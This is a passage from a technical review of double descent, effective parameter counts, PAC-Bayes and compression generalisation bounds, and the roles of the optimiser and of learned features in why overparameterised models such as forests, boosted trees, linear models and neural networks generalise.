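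Goulet Coulombe also objects that Wyner and colleagues do not explain why the damage stays local, and offers an explanation. A tree chooses its splits one at a time and never revises them, so late splits that fit noise cannot change the useful early ones. In least squares, by contrast, adding useless features changes all the coefficients. Suppose the early splits have isolated a region with 20 training examples whose labels differ only by noise of variance s². A fully grown tree gives a new input in that region one of the 20 labels, so noise adds s² to the expected squared error. If the trees pick among the 20 labels at random, the forest's average approaches the mean of all 20, and noise adds only s²/20. A single tree pruned at exactly the right place would also predict that mean.

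The choices made in growing real trees aren't perfectly random, but they seem to come close. In simulations with 400 training examples and five artificial problems, growing a forest's trees deeper never made its predictions worse, whereas the predictions of single trees often got worse beyond a certain depth.

### The horizontal axis in the tree experiments

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019) named double descent in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, which built partly on Wyner's work. They argued that the same curve describes neural networks, random forests and boosting.

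For the forests, they measured capacity by the number of leaves and trained on 10,000 MNIST digits. They started with one small tree and let it have more leaves until it fitted the training data. A tree can't have more leaves than there are training examples, so they then enlarged the model by averaging increasing numbers of fully grown trees. They left out bootstrap sampling in the main experiment so that each tree would fit all the data, and the trees differed only in the random features available at each split. Test error fell, rose as the single tree approached an exact fit, and fell again once they added trees. Forests with bootstrap sampling gave similar curves.

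They did much the same for boosting, with trees of at most ten leaves. They added trees until the ensemble fitted the training data, then averaged several separately boosted ensembles. They multiplied each tree's correction by 0.85 to reach an exact fit quickly. With a smaller value of 0.1, double descent was less apparent.

Belkin and colleagues use smoothness to explain all of these curves. A larger model class contains more functions that fit the data, including smoother ones, and suitable training methods find these smoother functions. For networks and linear models, they measure smoothness by the norm of the solution. For forests, they say that averaging many jagged trees gives a smoother function than any single tree.

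Curth and colleagues repeated the experiments and then varied the number of leaves per tree and the number of trees separately. When they added leaves but kept the number of trees fixed, test error followed a U-shaped or L-shaped curve. When they added trees but kept the number of leaves fixed, it fell and levelled off. A second descent appeared only when they first added leaves and then added trees. They could also shift or remove the peak by starting to add trees before the single tree had fitted the data. Boosting behaved the same way when they varied the number of rounds and the number of averaged ensembles separately.

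This is strong evidence against treating the forest curve as a counterpart of the ResNet curve. The ResNet experimenters only widened the network, and the peak moved with the interpolation threshold when the data changed. In the forest experiments, the second descent begins wherever the experimenter switches from growing deeper trees to adding more trees.

Goulet Coulombe had made this objection in 2020. Each tree in a forest is fitted separately, whereas each boosted tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, so averaging more imperfect trees doesn't bring a forest's training error down to zero. Adding trees therefore increases averaging but not capacity, and a forest's test error should have a single descent as its trees get deeper.

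Buschjäger and Morik (2021), in *There is no Double-Descent in Random Forests*, looked for double descent on five data sets of about 15,000 to 45,000 examples each. They trained forests of 256 trees and raised the limit on leaves per tree from 2 to 16,384. The forests' test error descended only once on four of the data sets and rose slightly at the end on the fifth. For single trees, test error followed the textbook U-shaped curve on four of the five.

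A later replication adds less than it seems to. In *Evaluating Double Descent in Machine Learning*, Comesaña Cimadevila (2025) predicted resistance to the drug isoniazid from the genomes of tuberculosis bacteria. Scaling tree size and then the number of trees made the squared error fall to about 0.115, rise to between 0.135 and 0.145, and then fall to about 0.10. Scaling only one of the two produced a U-shaped or L-shaped error curve. For example, the error of trees with up to 100 leaves fell from 0.136 for one tree to 0.097 for fifty.

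However, a single tree with up to 500 leaves has an error of 0.145 in one part of the study and 0.194 in another. It is also unclear what counts as a training example. The study uses 500 bacterial samples, but its data matrix has 765,413 rows, roughly one for each mutation in each sample. If the rows are the examples, a tree with 500 leaves is probably far from fitting the training data exactly, and rows from the same sample may be in both the training set and the test set. The study's runs on artificial data don't have this problem and show the same pattern, so they support Curth's argument better.

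### Effective parameters and a small example

Curth and colleagues also propose a replacement for the raw parameter count. It applies to any method whose prediction is a weighted sum of training labels, w₁(x)y₁ + … + wₙ(x)yₙ, as it is for kernel regression. A tree predicts the average label in a leaf, so it has this form, and so do forests and boosted trees. For a chosen set of inputs, the number of effective parameters is

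n × the average, over those inputs, of w₁(x)² + … + wₙ(x)²

For ordinary least squares with fewer features than examples, this count equals the number of features when we evaluate it at the training inputs. For a rule that averages the k nearest labels, each weight is 1/k, so the squared weights add up to 1/k and the count is n/k.

Suppose there are 100 training examples with distinct labels. A tree with 20 examples in each leaf predicts by giving 20 labels a weight of 1/20 each, so its effective count is 100/20 = 5, the same as its number of leaves. A fully grown tree gives one label a weight of 1, so its count is 100. If we average ten fully grown trees, trained without bootstrap samples, and each bases its prediction for a new input on a different example, ten labels get a weight of 1/10 each. The squares of these weights add up to 1/10, so the count is 100/10 = 10.

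| Model | Total leaves | Effective parameters, new inputs | Effective parameters, training inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tree, 20 examples per leaf | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| One fully grown tree | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Ten fully grown trees | 1,000 | 10 | 100 |

At a training input, all ten trees return that example's label, so the count stays at 100. Trees usually agree to some extent on new inputs too. If four trees picked the same example and the other six each picked a different one, the count would be 22.

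The effective parameter count doesn't show how easy a model is to read. The ten trees have a tenth of the single tree's effective parameters on new inputs, but a person checking them would have to go through ten times as many leaves.

On MNIST, the effective number of parameters for new inputs rose until the experiment switched from adding leaves to adding trees, and then fell. When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against this number instead of the raw parameter count, the second descent folded back over the first part of the curve, leaving shapes close to the textbook U. The same happened for boosting.

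It matters that the measure takes averaging into account. Buschjäger and Morik used a different one, based on the average size of the trees in a forest. Adding trees doesn't change that average, so the second descent disappears. But their measure doesn't predict which model will do better. On four of the five data sets, forests scored as more complex than single trees but predicted better. Buschjäger and Morik also trained a forest to imitate an overfitted tree, and a single tree to imitate a good forest. The tree overfitted and the forest didn't, even though the forest had the higher measured complexity.

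Curth's measure leaves out some of a tree's sensitivity to noise. It treats the weights as given, but a tree uses the labels to choose its splits, so changing a label can also change the weights.

### The extension to linear regression

The second axis is harder to see in linear regression, because only the number of features grows. Curth and colleagues find it in the minimum-norm solution. They prove that with n examples and more than n features, this solution is the same as a two-step procedure. The first step ignores the labels and finds the n perpendicular directions along which the training inputs vary. The second step is ordinary least squares on those n directions. With 100 examples and 1,000 features, the labels therefore determine only 100 coefficients. Adding more features changes the directions but not the number of coefficients.

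They then varied the two quantities separately, using random features of MNIST digits. Fitting more directions gave a U-shaped error curve, while adding features with the number of fitted directions fixed gave an L-shaped one. They alternated between the two to produce curves with several peaks, some at more than n features. They also found second descents in models that never fitted the training data exactly.

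The algebra is right, but the argument is weaker here than it is for forests. With forests, the experimenter decides when to stop growing the tree and start averaging. Linear regression uses the same rule on both sides of the threshold, which is to choose the smallest weights among those with the least training error. The change at p = n follows from that rule, so someone who keeps adding features will reach the peak without changing the method.

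The distinction between training inputs and new inputs may help explain why statisticians overlooked the second descent for so long. Much of the older theory measured error by drawing fresh labels at the *same* inputs. A model that fits the training data exactly predicts the old label at each of these inputs. The old and fresh labels have independent noise, each with variance s², so the expected squared error is 2s² for every interpolating model, however many features it has, and this measure can't show a second descent.

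### Effective parameters in neural networks

Curth and colleagues left the case of deep networks open in 2023. These networks are harder to analyse because a trained network's output isn't an explicit weighted sum of the training labels. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* gets round this by following the network through training. The final output equals the starting output plus the changes made by each training step. If each step is small, the change in output is nearly linear in the change to the network's weights. With squared error as the training objective, each change in output is then a weighted sum of the training labels plus a part that depends on the network's starting outputs. Adding up the steps gives a weight for every label, and these weights give an effective parameter count.

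The approximation is good when the steps are small, but becomes less accurate as they get larger. For a three-layer network trained on 1,000 digits, its error was negligible at low learning rates, and orders of magnitude below that of a single linear approximation around the starting weights. The calculation probably takes too much computing power for very large networks.

The paper's CIFAR-10 networks had one hidden layer and learned to tell cats from dogs. As the networks grew wider beyond the interpolation threshold, their effective parameter count kept rising on training inputs but fell on new ones. The fall matches what Curth and colleagues found in trees and linear regression, but it supports only the part of their argument about effective parameters. Network width is a single axis, and the experiment doesn't identify a second one within it.

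The same calculation shows that networks and boosted trees are formally similar. Both build a prediction step by step, and each step adds the current errors on the training examples, weighted by how similar those examples are to the new input. For a boosted tree, two inputs are similar if they fall into the same leaf. For a network, the similarity depends on how the current weights affect the two outputs, and it changes as the network learns.

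### Boosted trees on a single axis

Kanoh (2026), in *Double Descent in Gradient Boosting Decision Trees via Split-Candidate Scaling*, found that a single boosted ensemble can show a second descent, so the effect in boosting does not come only from averaging separate ensembles. Boosting software usually restricts each numerical feature to a short list of thresholds at which a tree may split. Kanoh lengthened these lists while keeping the depth of the trees, the number of rounds and the learning rate fixed. This widened the range of regions the trees could form without changing the number of trees or the maximum number of leaves.

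One can treat each possible region as a feature in a linear model. For trees of depth two, with M thresholds spread evenly over d input features, the number of independent region features is at most about

1 + M + ½d(d − 1)(M/d)²

The main data set covers Californian house prices and has 8 input features. Kanoh trained on 1,000 examples. The formula reaches 1,000 at M = 47, or about six thresholds per feature. Test error peaked near that point, where training error was already close to zero, and then fell again.

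The formula also predicts that deeper trees should reach the peak with fewer thresholds, because they can combine more of them, and that larger training sets should need more. Kanoh found both effects. Swapping some of the training labels made the peak higher but left it in roughly the same place. Three widely used boosting programs, XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, all produced a peak. In a further test, CatBoost's error rose and then fell on all 18 data sets, with a median rise of 0.40 and a median fall of 0.46, in units of the target's standard deviation.

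Kanoh attributes the peak to directions along which the training examples hardly vary, the same cause as in linear regression. To test this, the study computed a fixed similarity function from random trees and used it to train a kernel method. The kernel method's error closely followed that of a version of CatBoost with nearly random splits. Standard CatBoost uses the errors to choose its splits, so the theory doesn't strictly cover it, but its peak was in a similar place.

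The peak took a lot of training to appear. The final models had a million rounds of boosting, and after only a few rounds there was no clear peak. As with neural networks, a user who stops training early might never see the peak.

Random forests showed no peak in this experiment, but their trees also had a depth of two, and so at most four leaves each. Such a forest can't come close to fitting 1,000 different house prices. The result is therefore weak evidence about fully grown forests, and the experiments of Buschjäger and Morik are better evidence.

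### Effective parameters as a measure of variance

The question of double descent is largely settled for random forests. The second descent comes from averaging trees, and it disappears when the number of trees stays fixed. But forests still predict well despite fitting wrong labels, so they remain an example of overfitting that does little harm.

For the other models, plotting error against the effective number of parameters mostly restates the puzzle. If the weights don't depend on the labels and the noise has variance s², noise adds exactly s² × (effective parameters on new inputs)/n to the expected test error. The effective count is therefore the variance term of the bias-variance decomposition in different units. The plot will often be U-shaped, because methods that depend less on individual labels tend to have more bias.

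The equal-variance regression with 100 examples, a signal of strength 5 and noise variance 1 shows what the count does and doesn't capture:

| Features | Effective parameters, training inputs | Effective parameters, new inputs | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 100 | 1 |
| 90 | 90 | 900 | 9 |
| 110 | 100 | 1,000 | 10.45 |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 11 | 4.61 |

The models with 50 and 200 features have the same effective count on new inputs, but the 200-feature model has three and a half times the excess risk because it misses half of the signal. The effective count therefore can't rank models by itself. It also can't replace the capacity measures of classical theory, which apply to a whole model class before training, because the effective count of a tree or network can be computed only after training.

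The measure is still useful because it requires no test labels and, unlike the raw parameter count, distinguishes how many parameters a model has from how strongly its predictions depend on single examples. The falling effective counts also confirm that variance need not keep rising as a model gains parameters.

Larger models depend less on individual labels. In forests, averaging reduces this dependence. In linear regression, extra features reduce it by removing the directions along which the training inputs hardly vary, and Kanoh's results suggest that extra thresholds do the same for boosted trees. The telescoping experiments measured the same decline in small neural networks but didn't establish the cause.

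## Generalisation bounds: does one theory explain neural networks and other models?

So far each model class has had its own explanation of why an exact fit may do little harm: many weak directions in linear regression, slowly falling eigenvalues in kernel methods, and averaging in forests. Wilson argues in an ICML 2025 position paper that one decades-old explanation covers them all. He writes that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did".

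### A flexible model with a soft preference

The traditional way to avoid overfitting is to rule models out. For example, a convolutional network excludes most of the weight settings that a fully connected network allows, so that it treats a pattern the same way wherever it appears in an image. Wilson calls this a restriction bias. He recommends a soft inductive bias instead, which keeps every model available but favours some over others when they fit the data equally well.

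His main example is a polynomial w₀ + w₁x + … + w_J x^J, fitted by minimising

misfit to the data + w₀² + γw₁² + γ²w₂² + … + γ^J w_J², with γ above 1

If γ is 2, a coefficient of 1 adds 2 to the penalty when it is on x, 1,024 when it is on x¹⁰ and 32,768 when it is on x¹⁵. When the data lie on a straight line, the fit uses almost nothing beyond the first two terms, however large J is. When the data curve, it uses higher terms only as much as necessary. If misfit is weighted heavily enough, the polynomial will also pass through points with purely random labels. Wilson demonstrates all three behaviours with a polynomial of degree 150. He also compared a penalised polynomial of degree 15 with unpenalised ones of degrees 2 and 15. On three problems and at every training set size, the penalised polynomial matched or beat the better of the other two.

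The polynomial passes the random-label test that made neural networks look strange, but its overfitting is benign only in Wilson's looser sense. If the degree is very high, an exact fit with the smallest penalised coefficients is a kernel method, and the kernel's eigenvalues fall exponentially. Mallinar and colleagues classify the overfitting of such kernels as catastrophic when the noise is mixed in with the signal.

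A soft bias seems to do little harm even where a restriction would have been right. Wilson cites 2021 work by Marc Finzi and colleagues in which networks with a soft bias towards rotational symmetry often did as well as networks with the symmetry built in, and much better when the data were only roughly symmetric. More surprisingly, he notes that vision transformers, which have no built-in rule about shifted images, can after training respond to shifts more consistently than convolutional networks, which have such a rule but in which sampling artefacts break it.

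### The countable-hypothesis bound

The formal part of the case is a short theorem. Before seeing any data, give every possible model h a weight P(h), so that the weights add up to at most 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model satisfies

true risk ≤ training error + Δ√((log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ)/(2n))

Here n is the number of independent training examples, and Δ is the range of the loss, which is 1 for error rates. The term log 1/P(h) raises the bound more for a model that had little weight in advance. The term log 1/δ raises it more when greater confidence is required, but is only about 3 at 95 per cent.

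For a model chosen in advance, the probability that its true risk exceeds its training error by more than t is at most exp(−2nt²/Δ²), by Hoeffding's inequality. We then choose t separately for each model h so that this bound equals P(h)δ. Adding the bounds over all models gives at most δ, and solving for t gives the square root. The proof does not depend on what kind of model h is, how it was trained, or where the data come from.

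File sizes give a convenient way to choose the weights. If a model h takes K bits to store, we can set P(h) = 2^(−K), so that log 1/P(h) is 0.693K. These weights add up to at most 1 if no file is the beginning of another, which takes a few extra bits to arrange. The length of the shortest possible file is called the model's Kolmogorov complexity. Nobody can compute it in general, but the length of any file that stores the model is an upper limit on it, and so gives a valid generalisation bound.

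The table applies this to 50,000 training examples, as in CIFAR-10, at 95 per cent confidence.

| Model or information to store | Bits | Added to training error |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree with 100 leaves | about 2,500 | 0.13 |
| Model that compresses to one kilobyte | 8,000 | 0.24 |
| 50,000 random labels, ten classes | about 166,000 | 1.07 |
| Model that compresses to 100 kilobytes | 800,000 | 2.35 |
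| The small Inception network at 32 bits per weight | about 53 million | 19 |

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bounds in the last three rows guarantee nothing. This is the right result for the random labels, since a network that has memorised them has a true error of 90 per cent. Each label carries log₂ 10, or 3.32, bits of information, and almost no set of 50,000 random labels can be compressed to noticeably fewer bits per label. A network that has memorised them must take up at least that much space.

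For a model with no training errors, the same reasoning gives a tighter limit on the error, 1 − (P(h)δ)^(1/n). The 8,000-bit model is then guaranteed an error of at most 10.5 per cent. For a network that stores the random labels as compactly as possible, the limit is 90 per cent, which equals its true error.

Zhang and colleagues had asked for a measure of complexity that differs between real and random labels. File size meets this requirement because it is measured on the trained model, whereas VC dimension and Rademacher complexity describe the whole model class and so are the same for both kinds of label.

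The last row of the table shows how much compression the argument needs. Fitting the Inception network into 8,000 bits would leave one bit for every 206 weights. Whether trained networks can be compressed that far is an empirical question.

### PAC-Bayes and the computed bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") extend the idea from single models to distributions over models. One picks a prior P before seeing the data and a second distribution Q afterwards, and the bound applies to the average risk of models drawn from Q. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), which measures how far Q has moved from P, replaces log 1/P(h). If Q is the prior restricted to a region that held a share m of its probability, the divergence is log 1/m. For a region with a millionth of the prior probability, that is about 14 nats, or 20 bits, however many weights the models have.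 This helps when many neighbouring weight settings work equally well, because the divergence then need not include the information required to specify the weights exactly.

*How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple case with two classifiers that have equal prior weight. On 500 examples, one makes no mistakes and the other is wrong half the time. A classifier drawn from the prior is wrong a quarter of the time on average, but moving nearly all the weight to the better one gives a guaranteed error of at most 6.2 per cent.

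Wilson explains that such bounds can also apply to networks that aren't randomised, and that they needn't get worse as networks grow, though people often assume otherwise. Putting all of Q on one model gives a bound much like the countable one, which covers ordinary trained networks because a computer stores weights with finite precision. Some recent bounds improve with size because larger networks can compress to smaller files after training.

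The best-known figure comes from Sanae Lotfi and colleagues, who in 2022 bounded the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of parameters at 16.6 per cent, with at least 95 per cent confidence. The small Inception network had a measured test error of about 14 per cent. The two networks are different, so comparing these figures doesn't show how tight the bound is, but a guarantee computed without test data was now within the range of ordinary performance. The simple bound above would give 16.6 per cent only for a network with a perfect training score and a file of under 4,000 bits.

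Lotfi's group also computed the bound for networks along a double-descent curve. Past the peak, the larger networks had similar training errors but could be compressed more, so the bound fell with the test error in the second descent.

Language models are harder to bound, since their usual loss has no upper limit and the words in a text are not independent. The large amount of training data helps. A model with a billion 4-bit weights takes up 4 billion bits, and with 20 billion independent examples the simple bound would add only 0.26 of the loss range. Wilson reports that Lotfi's group in 2024 and Finzi and colleagues in 2025 obtained informative bounds for models with billions of parameters. Unlike the earlier image results, these bounds do not require mapping the weights into a smaller space first. He adds that the work by Finzi and colleagues accounts for the Chinchilla scaling laws,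 which describe how a language model's loss falls as its size and training data grow.

A network that compresses into a short file can still be hard to interpret. The CIFAR-10 bounds confine the weights to a subspace of far fewer dimensions, so a short list of numbers determines all the millions of weights. To find out why the network classified a photograph as a cat, someone would still have to expand the list and trace the computation through the full network.

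### Noisy labels

Wilson also applies these bounds to models that fit a mixture of signal and noise, but the case is weaker here. Suppose a tenth of the labels in a ten-class problem are wrong at random. A model that reproduces them all has to store which labels are wrong and what each wrong label is, which takes about 0.79 bits per training example, or 39,000 bits for 50,000 examples. Even the sharper bound cannot fall below 42 per cent, although the best possible error on such labels is 10 per cent. More data doesn't help, because the noise to be stored grows in proportion to the number of examples. PAC-Bayes has the same problem, since the share of the prior that fits a random pattern of errors shrinks at the same rate.

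This limitation applies to every model class. In the MNIST experiment by Belkin and colleagues, the nearest-neighbour rule and the Laplace kernel both reproduced every wrong label, but only the nearest-neighbour rule lost much accuracy. Each model can be stored as the training set plus a few lines of code, so a bound based on file size gives both about the same useless guarantee. Such a bound can explain how a network memorises noise in one run and learns from real labels in another. Distinguishing harmless from harmful noise within one run requires the more specific theorems about linear regression and kernels.

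### Whether "simple" does the work

The most searching objection is a philosophical one from Sterkenburg and colleagues. They point out that the classical theorems tie the simplicity of a model class to a small generalisation gap, whereas the new explanations appeal to the simplicity of a single model, such as its small norm, smooth shape or short description. They argue that no comparable theorem exists for single models, and that calling them "simple" makes a substantive assumption look like a familiar rule of method.

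They doubt that one will be found, for two main reasons. First, a small class may consist entirely of complicated models, and the classical guarantee still applies to it. Second, whether a model is simple depends on the language used to describe it. The class of functions sin(αx) has a single parameter but infinite VC dimension, and any model with a long description in one code has a short description in some other code.

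Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss the countable-hypothesis bound in footnotes, though it looks like exactly the theorem they say is missing. They identify it as a textbook result for structural risk minimisation, the classical method that trades fit against complexity, and ask whether Wilson's account is simply regularisation. They write that the PAC-Bayes compression bounds are tight only when the models that fit the data happen to be compressible under the chosen prior. That compressibility is an assumption about the learning problem and doesn't follow from the bounds.

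The second remark is right, but it is a weaker objection than it seems. The bound holds for any source of independent examples, so it needs no assumption about the problem. We need an assumption only to expect that some short model will fit well. The same is true of classical theory. A small class of models guarantees a small gap between training and test error, but whether the class contains an accurate model depends on the problem, as Sterkenburg and his co-authors themselves say. So the objection has less force against Wilson's bounds than against appeals to smoothness or small norms that come with no bound.

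The point about codes holds up better. A network filled with random weights before anyone sees the data can be assigned the one-bit code "1". Its penalty with 50,000 examples is then 0.006, although it is not simple in any ordinary sense. It will get about nine photographs in ten wrong, and the bound correctly implies that its error on new photographs will be similar. The guarantee works because there are fewer than 2^(k+1) codes of at most k bits, so if k is small compared with n, it is unlikely that any bad model among them fits the training data by luck. *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (Gerbelot, Karagulyan and colleagues, 2023) makes the same observation in classical terms, noting that the class of all programs up to a given length has a capacity of at most about that length. The guarantee depends on the model being on a short list drawn up in advance. This supports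 Sterkenburg's view that the simplicity of the individual models is incidental, but it also means that Wilson does have a theorem.

Wilson replies that the choice of language matters little, because a program written for one general-purpose language will run in another if we add a translator. The two description lengths therefore differ by at most the length of the translator, which he puts at kilobytes and calls negligible next to data sets of terabytes. It isn't negligible for the classic experiments on CIFAR-10, where a five-kilobyte translator would by itself add 0.53 to the bound. With ten billion examples, at the scale of language models, it would add about 0.001.

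A remaining question is why networks trained on photographs have short descriptions in the codes people use. Wilson points to work by Micah Goldblum and colleagues, who find that both networks and real-world data tend towards low Kolmogorov complexity. Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several ways to justify assuming such simplicity. The world may be simple, though they doubt this as a general claim. People may collect and label data in ways that leave simple patterns in them. Or the assumption may hold only locally, as in Robert Batterman and James Woodward's argument that natural images have a particular statistical structure that deep networks are good at finding. These are all claims about data, and a penalised polynomial depends on them as much as a network does.

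### What a tight bound explains

Picard-Weibel and colleagues address the same gap with a proof. They show that, for a large family of PAC-Bayes bounds, the best achievable guarantee depends only on how training error is distributed among models drawn at random from the prior.

They then calculate what prior a tight bound requires. To certify an error of 1.5 per cent on MNIST with one standard bound, 60,000 examples and δ = 0.035, the prior must give a probability of at least 5.3 × 10⁻¹² to models with a training error below 1.65 per cent. Guessing each label independently would achieve such a low error with a probability below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰. A prior that already sorted the digits perfectly into ten groups and then named the groups at random would get a perfect score with probability 2.8 × 10⁻⁷, which is enough. With 20 groups, the probability would be about 10⁻²⁰, which is too low. A prior that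 yields a tight bound must therefore contain most of the relevant knowledge before training begins.

Many published bounds obtain such a prior by training on part of the data. Picard-Weibel and colleagues reanalysed fourteen of these results and found that in thirteen, using the remaining data as a test set would have given a better guarantee. In such cases the bound confirms that the network generalises but doesn't explain why.

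Lotfi's 2022 bound avoids this criticism because its prior favours compressible networks and doesn't depend on the data. Picard-Weibel and colleagues accept that but credit the idea of compression rather than PAC-Bayes, which seems fair. Certifying a network's accuracy requires neither, since testing it on 10,000 held-out photographs measures its accuracy to within about 1.2 percentage points. The bounds are valuable because they identify a measurable property, compressibility, that is enough for good prediction and that networks lack when they have memorised random labels. They don't explain how ordinary training produces compressible networks.

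### Optimiser or volume

Neural networks tend to learn compressible solutions even though nobody specifies that they should. One possible explanation is the optimiser, meaning stochastic gradient descent and its relatives. The other is that perhaps the great majority of weight settings that fit the training data also predict well, so any reasonable training method would find one. Wilson favours the second explanation. He thinks solutions whose weights can shift without much loss of fit take up a rapidly growing share of the space of possible weights as networks get larger, and that the optimiser's own bias can help but isn't necessary.

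The idea connects directly with PAC-Bayes. If a share m of random networks fits the training labels, the bound for a network drawn at random from that share has a complexity term of log(1/m).

The test is a procedure called guess-and-check, which draws random weights until a network fits every training example. *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, by Chiang, Ni and colleagues, reported that networks found this way, and by other gradient-free methods, had test accuracy comparable to that of gradient-trained networks when the training sets were very small. *Neural Redshift* (2024), by Damien Teney and colleagues, attributes this to how a network turns weights into functions. The result held with a different loss function but not with an architecture designed to have no preference for simple functions.

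Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a flaw in the comparison. They trained 2,000 small convolutional networks on 16 examples to tell handwritten zeros from sevens, and found another 2,000 by guess-and-check. With the starting weights that Chiang's group had used, average test accuracy was 83.6 per cent for gradient descent and 82.8 per cent for guess-and-check. But those weights were so large that once a network classified its 16 examples correctly, its extreme outputs made the loss almost zero and training practically stopped. With standard starting weights, gradient descent reached 96.3 per cent. The accuracy of guess-and-check didn't change, because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network doesn't alter its classifications.

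These results partly support both explanations. A network picked at random from those that fit 16 examples is right about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for chance, without any help from an optimiser. Gradient descent lowers the error rate from about 17 per cent to 4 per cent. When Peleg and Hein widened the networks, gradient descent became more accurate and guess-and-check stayed roughly the same, so the benefit of width, at least in these experiments, came from the optimiser. Adding layers made guess-and-check worse and gradient descent worse or no better, which suggests that the effect of depth comes from the architecture.

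The evidence from networks covers only tiny two-class problems, because guess-and-check needs more draws with each additional example. Coin tosses match 16 two-class labels once in 65,536 tries, and no one can run guess-and-check on 50,000 photographs.

Linear regression shows why width might hurt guess-and-check. In the equal-variance example with 100 training examples, 200 features, signal strength r² = 5 and noise variance 1, guess-and-check draws each weight from a Gaussian with variance r²/p, where p is the number of features, and keeps only draws that fit the labels exactly. On average these draws equal the minimum-norm solution, but each also has a random part in the directions the data don't constrain, which adds r²(1 − n/p) to the expected error, where n is the number of training examples. The excess risk is 6.0, compared with 3.5 for the minimum-norm solution, and is worse than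 always predicting zero. With 1,000 features it is 9.1, compared with 4.6. Gradient descent from zero avoids the extra error because it ends at the minimum-norm solution, so the optimiser matters here too, and matters more as the model grows.

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves something similar for matrix factorisation, a simplified network used to recover a low-rank matrix from a few measurements. With certain activation functions, or none, guess-and-check gets worse as the network widens, until it does no better than a random draw that ignores the data. Earlier theory shows that gradient descent succeeds on such problems. But when layers are added to a network with no activation function, guess-and-check improves until it is perfect, probably because a product of many random matrices is already close to the lowest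 possible rank. So in this setting, whether gradient descent is needed depends on whether the network grows wider or deeper, and depth has the opposite effect from the one Peleg and Hein measured.

*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) proves a result for ReLU networks that supports the volume explanation. It considers a network of width W and depth D whose weights are drawn uniformly from all bounded settings that fit the training data. If a smaller network of width w and depth d can reproduce the true function, the random network's error rate is at most of order wdWD/n, ignoring logarithmic factors. This is because the large network can reproduce the small one in so many ways that these settings take up far more volume than those that fit the data but predict badly. With W = 1,000, D = 10, w = 10 and d = 3, the product wdWD is 300,000, whereas the large network has about 9 million weights.

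The guarantee still loosens as W grows, so it doesn't explain why wider networks often do better. Madhow and Wang also show that if a fixed share ε of the labels is wrong and the depth grows with the data, the error is at most of order Wε, which resembles tempered overfitting. For a network of width 1,000, this bound is informative only when fewer than about one label in a thousand is wrong.

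## Comparisons in which neural networks do behave differently

Zhang's Inception network was about 32 percentage points more accurate on CIFAR-10 than a Gaussian process, and a bound that holds for every model class doesn't explain that gap. Wilson attributes much of the difference between networks and other models to learned features. If he is right, the relevant comparison is between models that learn their features, including some that are not neural networks, and models that don't.

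### Fixed and learned features

Wilson writes most model classes in the form

f(x, w) = w·φ(x)

where φ(x) lists the features, which the user picks before training, and w holds their weights. A neural network has the form

f(x, w, v) = w·φ(x, v)

where w holds the weights of the last layer and v those of all the earlier layers. Training changes v as well, so it changes the features.

Learning features changes which inputs a model treats as similar. It is not needed for flexibility, since some kernels with fixed features can approximate any continuous function. Wilson's example is predicting the angle at which a face is turned in a photograph. Photographs of two people at the same angle may differ in nearly every pixel, so a kernel that compares pixels treats them as unrelated. A network can learn features that place them close together, and can then predict a rotation of 60 degrees after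 training only on quite different angles. The pixel kernel would need examples close to 60 degrees.

### Very wide networks as kernel methods

A very wide network can have trainable features and still hardly change them, which is how Hastie and colleagues connect networks with linear regression. Let θ stand for all its weights and θ₀ for their starting values. If training moves the weights only slightly, then

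f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) lists how strongly the output responds to a small change in each weight. It depends on the starting weights but not on the training labels, so it acts as a fixed φ(x), and the changes in the weights act as w. The corresponding similarity function is the neural tangent kernel:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀)

With squared error and small steps, training such a network amounts to kernel regression. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) calls this the lazy regime, a term from earlier work by Chizat and colleagues.

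Width can make a network lazy, meaning that its hidden units barely change during training. Suppose the output is the sum of m hidden units divided by √m, which is roughly what standard starting weights produce. If training shifts each unit by δ in the helpful direction, the output changes by about m × δ/√m, or δ√m. Changing the output by 1 therefore takes a shift of only 1/√m per unit, or 0.01 for 10,000 units. In the limit of infinite width, the units don't change at all. If we divide the sum by m instead, each unit has to shift by about 1 however wide the network is, so the network's features do change, which theorists call the rich regime.

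Simon and colleagues illustrate the difference by repeating one of Chizat's experiments, in which a network with 200 hidden units is trained to match the output of one with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its weights grew and gathered around the three directions the smaller network used. When they multiplied it by 30, the weights barely moved, although the training loss still fell.

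The theory of how kernels overfit therefore covers lazy networks too, and a network can beat its own tangent kernel only by leaving the lazy regime. In *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022) cite an experiment on CIFAR-10 in which the tangent kernel's test accuracy was more than 20 per cent lower than that of a well-regularised deep network. Lazy training does seem to occur in practice, though. Simon and colleagues point to evidence that fine-tuning a language model, meaning training it further on a narrower task, stays close to the lazy regime.

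### A proved gap in the data needed

Suppose each input consists of d independent Gaussian numbers, and the label is a polynomial of degree p that depends on only r directions, plus noise. With r = 1, for example, the label depends on a single weighted sum of the inputs, z = u·x. A fixed kernel needs about d^p examples to learn such a target, because it has no means of concentrating on the directions that matter. Damian and colleagues prove that gradient descent on a two-layer network needs only about

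d²r + dr^p

For d = 100, r = 2 and p = 4, that is 21,600 examples instead of 100 million, if we ignore constants and logarithmic factors.

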